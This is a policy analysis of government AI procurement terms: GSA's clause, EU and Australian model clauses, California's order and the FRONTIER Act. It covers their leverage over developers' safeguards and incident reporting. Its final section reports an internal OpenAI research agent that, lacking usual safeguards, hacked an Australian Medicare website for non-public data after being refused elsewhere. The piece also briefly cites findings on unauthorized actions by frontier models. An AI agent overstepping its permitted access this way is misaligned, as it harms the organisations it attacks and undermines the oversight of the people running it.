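Software developers can make a second version of a product much more easily than SpaceX can build a second capsule, and AI companies already make separate versions for government. Constellation Research's *Frontier AI companies land Department of Defense deals* lists Claude Gov, Grok for Government and a version of ChatGPT tailored for agencies. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reports that OpenAI also supplies custom versions for national security.

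A separate product may use the same model with the same safeguards and differ only in where it keeps the data. The clearest known case of different safeguards is Claude Gov, whose safeguards could not block anything. The government got a model with fewer restrictions, and the public version kept its existing restrictions.

This counts against the idea that government terms reach everyone, though here keeping separate versions protected the public. If Anthropic had sold only one version, the Pentagon's demands might have weakened the safeguards for all its customers. A developer has good reason to limit such a change to the government's version, because a hospital or a bank may not want a model whose filters cannot block anything.

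Whether a term spreads depends partly on which part of the service it changes. The table is a rough guide.

| What the term changes | Cost of keeping a government version separate | Likely effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Where the vendor stores data | Low, since separate environments exist | Almost none |
| Filters around the model | Low | Small, unless other customers want the same filters |
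| Refusals learned late in training | Moderate | Uncertain |
| Data and methods in the main training run | Very high | Large |
| Tests and reports | None, since one report can serve many buyers | Large if the vendor shares them |

Most of GSA's clause, including its data protections, change notices and right to test, falls in the first and last rows. A notice that a new version has weaker guardrails would be just as useful to the insurer, but GSA only requires the vendor to send it to the government. Requiring vendors to publish these notices, with sensitive details removed, would probably help private buyers more than most of the clause's terms on behavior.

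### How much leverage does the government have?

The government has very little leverage through direct revenue. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), set a ceiling of $200 million on each of its four agreements with frontier developers. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million over two years, OpenAI would receive $100 million a year, or about 0.2% of that revenue.

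The agreements are only part of federal spending. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* reports that the government had committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts in its 2026 data, and that those contracts could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, mostly at the Pentagon. The larger figure includes money that agencies may never spend. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* uses the same data and gives a 2024 total of $675 million, so commitments grew more than tenfold in two years. (Brookings printed a lower 2024 total that does not fit its own growth rate.)

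Even the $7.2 billion is far more than frontier developers receive. The total covers contracts that mention artificial intelligence in their descriptions, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, so it includes many other suppliers. It may also miss purchases in which AI is a minor feature. If OpenAI received all of it in one year, the money would equal about 14% of its revenue. The $7.2 billion is also about 0.3% of the $2.5 trillion that the world was expected to spend on AI in 2026, far below the 26% in the green-building study.

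But developers treat the government as more than a 0.2% customer. Tillipman points out that it buys, writes rules and controls access to federal business. It bought Anthropic's models and, in June 2026, restricted their export. Within days of that month's executive order, OpenAI said it would comply with the voluntary framework, and Anthropic called the order "an important step". Both companies had other reasons to cooperate, since they expected to help write the terms, and a voluntary system gave them a good argument against a mandatory one.

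Government work also brings prestige and access to classified problems. A bank may feel safer with a model that the military uses. Developers can learn from the NSA about threats they could not study on their own. A company without security clearances cannot compete for much of the Pentagon's future work. No public figures show what these benefits are worth.

Fear of exclusion is easier to document. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares in October 2026, it warned in its prospectus that the dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended. Customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) adds that the company thought government actions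 might also disrupt its business.

A prospectus is meant to list risks, and Anthropic's does so for about 94 pages, so we can't tell from the warning how much business the company lost. The warning does show why the size of a Pentagon agreement understates the pressure. If exclusion cost a company 2% of $50 billion in other annual sales, it would lose $1 billion a year, ten times the $100 million a year that a Pentagon agreement might pay.

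Still, Anthropic refused to drop its two bans even though it knew it might be excluded. Fear of exclusion is also a crude way to set a technical standard. It gives companies a reason to cooperate visibly, for instance by submitting a model early, but it does not set a limit on how many hidden instructions the model may obey. Officials can use the same pressure to demand fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did.

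### Contract terms and the bills before Congress

A statute could apply to developers whether or not they want the government's business. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would cover any company in US commerce that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Whether a company had the bill's heavier duties would depend on its revenue and AI spending.

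Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out those duties. The table compares them with GSA's clause.

| | GSA's AI clause | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Contractors that sell language models to agencies under new contracts | Developers above the computing threshold, with more duties for larger ones |
| Harms | Leaked data, inaccurate or biased answers, weakened guardrails | Catastrophes: at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
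| What the public sees | The clause, but not the notices or test results | Safety frameworks, reports on new models and redacted audits |
| Outside checks | Optional government tests | Annual audits for large developers; licensed verifiers for the largest |
| Main penalty | Suspension, termination and limited costs | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order |
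| How it could end | GSA rescinds it | Congress repeals or amends it |

The penalties would give the government much more financial leverage. A single violation lasting a year could cost a developer up to $365 million, while OpenAI might earn $100 million a year from its Pentagon agreement. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if no agency had bought it. The developer could challenge the suspension order in court, a hearing that has no equivalent for companies excluded by informal contract practice.

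Transparency is another clear advantage, because the insurer could read a developer's published risk assessment and audit summary without being a federal customer. The bill concerns catastrophes, however, so the insurer would not learn from these documents how well the model reads claim files.

Purchasing terms can take effect faster than legislation. GSA's clause took about seven and a half months from its first draft to its start date. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

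A Senate draft bill reported in September would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

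A law would probably last longer than a contract clause, but it would not by itself provide the tests. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework whose "procurement gate" would tie government purchases to safety requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the gate, like the proposed audits and severe-risk evaluations, relies on methods that do not yet exist. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would face the same problem.

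Even if Congress passed the bill, agencies would also need their own contract terms for ordinary failures. A wrong recommendation from the claims agent could cost a family its rent money but would fall far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, so the agency would have to write its own failure limit into the contract.

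## What do other governments and US states put in AI contracts?

An agency that needs its own terms for an AI contract can copy some from other governments. The European Union and Australia publish model clauses for public buyers, and California wants vendors to sign statements about their safeguards. The table compares these terms with GSA's clause.

| | Must buyers use it? | Evidence from testing | Who checks | Developer of the underlying model |
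|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU clauses for high-risk AI | No | Supplier's tests against limits agreed in advance | Supplier; buyer may audit | Described in the documents but not bound |
| Australia's contract template | No | Supplier's tests; acceptance tests optional | Supplier; buyer may also test | Buyer approves the model; seller stays responsible |
| California's 2026 order | Not yet; it asks for recommendations | None; signed statements about safeguards | The order names nobody | Covered only if it sells to the state itself |
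| GSA's clause | Yes, in new contracts for AI | Documents and testing methods on request | Government may test | Bound if it is a subcontractor that handles government data |

None of these texts sets a failure rate. The European and Australian ones do give the buyer a place to write one.

### The European Union's clauses

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2024 imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who is eligible for public benefits. The EU's first model contract clauses for AI came out in September 2023, before the Act was final. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes the later set, which has a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI, and a commentary.

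The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) turn many of the Act's duties into promises from the supplier to the buyer. Before delivery, the supplier must test the system against predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. One annex has a blank for the required levels of accuracy, where the benefits agency could write that its assistant may follow at most five of 1,000 hidden instructions. The supplier must also hand over its test logs, along with reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

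The supplier then assesses its own compliance. It also judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, a decision that NASA and the Pentagon reserve for a government official. An agency that wants one of its own officials to accept the risk before anyone uses the system would have to add that term itself.

The buyer's main protection is a right to audit the supplier once a year and after any "substantial modification". Auditors can interview staff, visit the supplier's premises and examine how it manages risk. This access is similar to NASA's insight into a contractor's work. The buyer may publish the conclusions and set a deadline for fixing problems, and a supplier that misses the deadline is in default. The buyer pays the auditor and compensates the supplier for its time, unless the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations.

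Frequent model updates could weaken this right. A modification counts as substantial only if the supplier had not planned for it in its first assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A supplier that announces monthly updates from the start could argue that none of them is substantial. The agency would then have one audit a year for about twelve versions.

The clauses also fit poorly when an integrator builds on someone else's frontier model. The integrator must describe the model and its license but need not impose the clauses on the developer. It must still promise that the data used to develop the system are representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. According to a drafting note, this article assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data. An integrator that rents a frontier model does not, so it must either make a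 promise it cannot check or negotiate the article's removal.

The light version covers similar subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*. Even the light version can be more than a buyer needs. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement* gives the example of a system that writes marketing copy for staff who remain responsible for it.

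Public buyers do not have to use either version, under the AI Act or otherwise. The Commission describes both as working documents that do not reflect its official position, and leaves responsibility for their use with the buyer.

The clauses may matter more now that the EU has delayed the Act's high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), these duties will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. An agency that signs a contract with the high-risk clauses today can hold its supplier to similar duties from the day of delivery. But the delay weakens the agency's bargaining position, because suppliers can now refuse work that the law would soon have required, or charge extra for it.

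In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticizes the 2025 update as minor. The commentary gives buyers little help fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract. This is a serious weakness in a voluntary text because the agencies most likely to need model clauses lack the lawyers to adapt them.

### Australia and Britain

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published its own model clauses in March 2025. The drafters considered the EU's clauses, according to AGS's *Legal update no. 327*, a bulletin from the government's legal service. The agency later built the clauses into a full contract for cloud services, the *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*. It offers the template as guidance, and buyers must adapt it to each purchase.

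The Australian template gives the buyer more control over the underlying model than the EU's clauses do. The seller may use only a model that the specification names or that the buyer has approved in writing. The seller also needs approval before making any change that would take the model outside the buyer's requirements. If the benefits agency included its limit of five failures in those requirements, an update that raised the number of failures to 40 would need approval. GSA's clause requires only that the vendor notify the buyer within seven days after identifying the change.

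The developer still has no duty to the buyer unless it is also the seller. The seller remains fully responsible for the service whichever model the buyer approves. Some terms apply to the whole supply chain, including a ban on products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Australian agencies must enforce that ban under a separate security direction.

The buyer may test the system, and the seller must test it under the government's AI technical standard. Acceptance tests are optional. If the buyer includes them and the system fails, the buyer can terminate the contract.

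Some of the wording is too strict for any vendor to satisfy. The vendor must ensure that the AI system "does not cause harm to any person". The vendor must also stop the system immediately on becoming aware of an "AI hazard", defined as any circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, including discrimination or disruption of a government service. Vendors know that every chatbot sometimes gives wrong answers, so this requirement, read literally, could prohibit them from ever running one. A buyer would do better to specify which failures require a shutdown and how many of each it will tolerate.

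The template also seems to contain a drafting error. In the clauses for off-the-shelf products, the buyer's power to approve a model refers to clause 44.3, which belongs to the alternative set for custom systems. Buyers of off-the-shelf products who follow the template's instructions will delete that set, leaving an approval power that refers to a missing clause.

Pollock (2026), in *DMP2's Software and Cloud module updated to combat ambiguity, unclear guidance*, reported on a consultation in which buyers and sellers on the government's digital marketplace asked for clearer guidance on AI provisions, among other things. This suggests that AI provisions come up in real purchases, though it does not show how many contracts include the model clauses.

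A British order for AI work from January to July 2026, published on the government's Contracts Finder website, excludes all of the supplier's own terms, even those it presents at delivery. The Australian template similarly gives no effect to terms that a user accepts by clicking "I agree". US agencies usually start from the vendor's terms when they buy commercial products. Excluding the vendor's terms prevents them from weakening the contract, but the buyer must then write any safety requirement itself. The British order form carries a 2020 copyright date, so much of its wording probably predates ChatGPT.

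British buyers can also read test results from the UK AI Security Institute, such as its July 2026 findings on unauthorized actions by two frontier models. These results could help a buyer decide whether to give a model internet access, but a benefits agency would learn little from them about how well the model reads claim files.

### California's order and the federal government

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) on 30 March, less than four weeks after the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The governor's announcement, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), presented the order as a response to weaker federal contracting standards.

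California Governor Gavin Newsom gave two state departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new vendor "certifications". Vendors would "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights, including unlawful surveillance. Newsom did not ask for test results or an outside check, so a vendor could describe an excellent policy without showing that its model follows it, much as defense contractors reported security scores that nobody had verified.

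The order is weaker than its publicity suggests. The law firm Akin's analysis, *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. Those contracts probably contain few safety terms, judging by the state contracts that Kim and Kesari studied.

California disagrees most sharply with Washington over blacklisted companies. Governor Newsom ordered the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, the state will issue guidance so that its agencies can easily keep buying from the company. PYMNTS connected this provision to the Anthropic dispute. The provision refers to "new" designations, so it may not cover Anthropic, which was designated before the order, but the officer may also review other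 federal purchasing changes.

The Pentagon's designation does not control what California buys for itself, so there is little direct legal conflict. The practical burden falls on contractors that serve both governments. To process state records with Claude while keeping it out of military work, a company would need separate systems or careful access rules.

Requirements on bias could cause more trouble. Federal agencies must buy models that are ideologically neutral, while California wants vendors to explain how they reduce harmful bias. If a developer trains its model to avoid stereotypes about immigrants, a state official might count this as a safeguard, while a federal official might call it ideological. As long as California asks only for an explanation, the developer can probably satisfy both governments. If California later set a pass mark on a bias test, the developer might need two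 versions of the model.

The Pentagon's and California's terms on surveillance differ less than the politics suggest. The Pentagon wants vendors to allow any lawful use, and California's order mentions only unlawful surveillance, so a vendor could accept both unless California later restricted surveillance that federal law allows.

### Would a contract have revealed the Medicare breach sooner?

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running training exercises to rate its models, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health research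 agency, it turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the delay from emails and text messages released in parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
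| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website had a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

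The breach happened during OpenAI's own research, so it may have had nothing to do with a government contract. But if OpenAI had been selling Services Australia a chatbot under the Australian template, would it have had to report the breach earlier?

The most obviously relevant term requires the seller to notify the buyer immediately if it knows or suspects that an "AI incident" has occurred. The definition covers harm, including a breach of law, from the development or use of "an AI System", so Services Australia could argue that the term applied to the internal agent. OpenAI could reply that a notice term in a chatbot contract covers only the chatbot. A court might well agree, because the broader reading would require every AI vendor to report every harmful AI failure it heard about anywhere.

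The buyer has a better case under a more general term, which requires the seller to immediately report any "significant event". This includes significant matters involving the seller that may affect its legal compliance or the government's reputation. The duty is not limited to the product. If a seller's AI agent hacked one of the seller's customers, the seller would struggle to argue that the event was not significant.

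Even so, the duty begins only when the seller becomes aware of the event. If OpenAI first learned of the breach on 12 August, immediate notice would have saved 29 of the 83 days. Saving the other 54 would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely during training, which a customer buying a chatbot has little power to demand. A contract would also have named a representative to receive the notice, so the warning might not have sat in a public inbox for a day and a half.

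The other regimes require less reporting. The EU's clauses require a supplier to tell the buyer when it corrects a non-compliant system, but this duty covers only the system it delivered. GSA's deadlines of 72 hours and seven days cover violations of its clause and changes to the model. California's order does not require suppliers to report incidents.

These terms protect only customers. If OpenAI had sold its chatbot to Australia's tax office but not to Services Australia, any contractual notice would have gone to the tax office. An agent can attack an organization that has never bought anything from the agent's developer, and that organization has no contract to rely on.

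Australia has therefore turned to legislation. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines, covering misaligned behavior as well as cyber incidents. It also found that the government's own procedures were not designed to recognize this kind of incident, which helps explain why the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

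On 10 November, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalize companies that fail to report cyber incidents to the government quickly or that refuse independent checks of their models by Australia's AI Safety Institute. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked where the government would find people who can test the models and investigate incidents.
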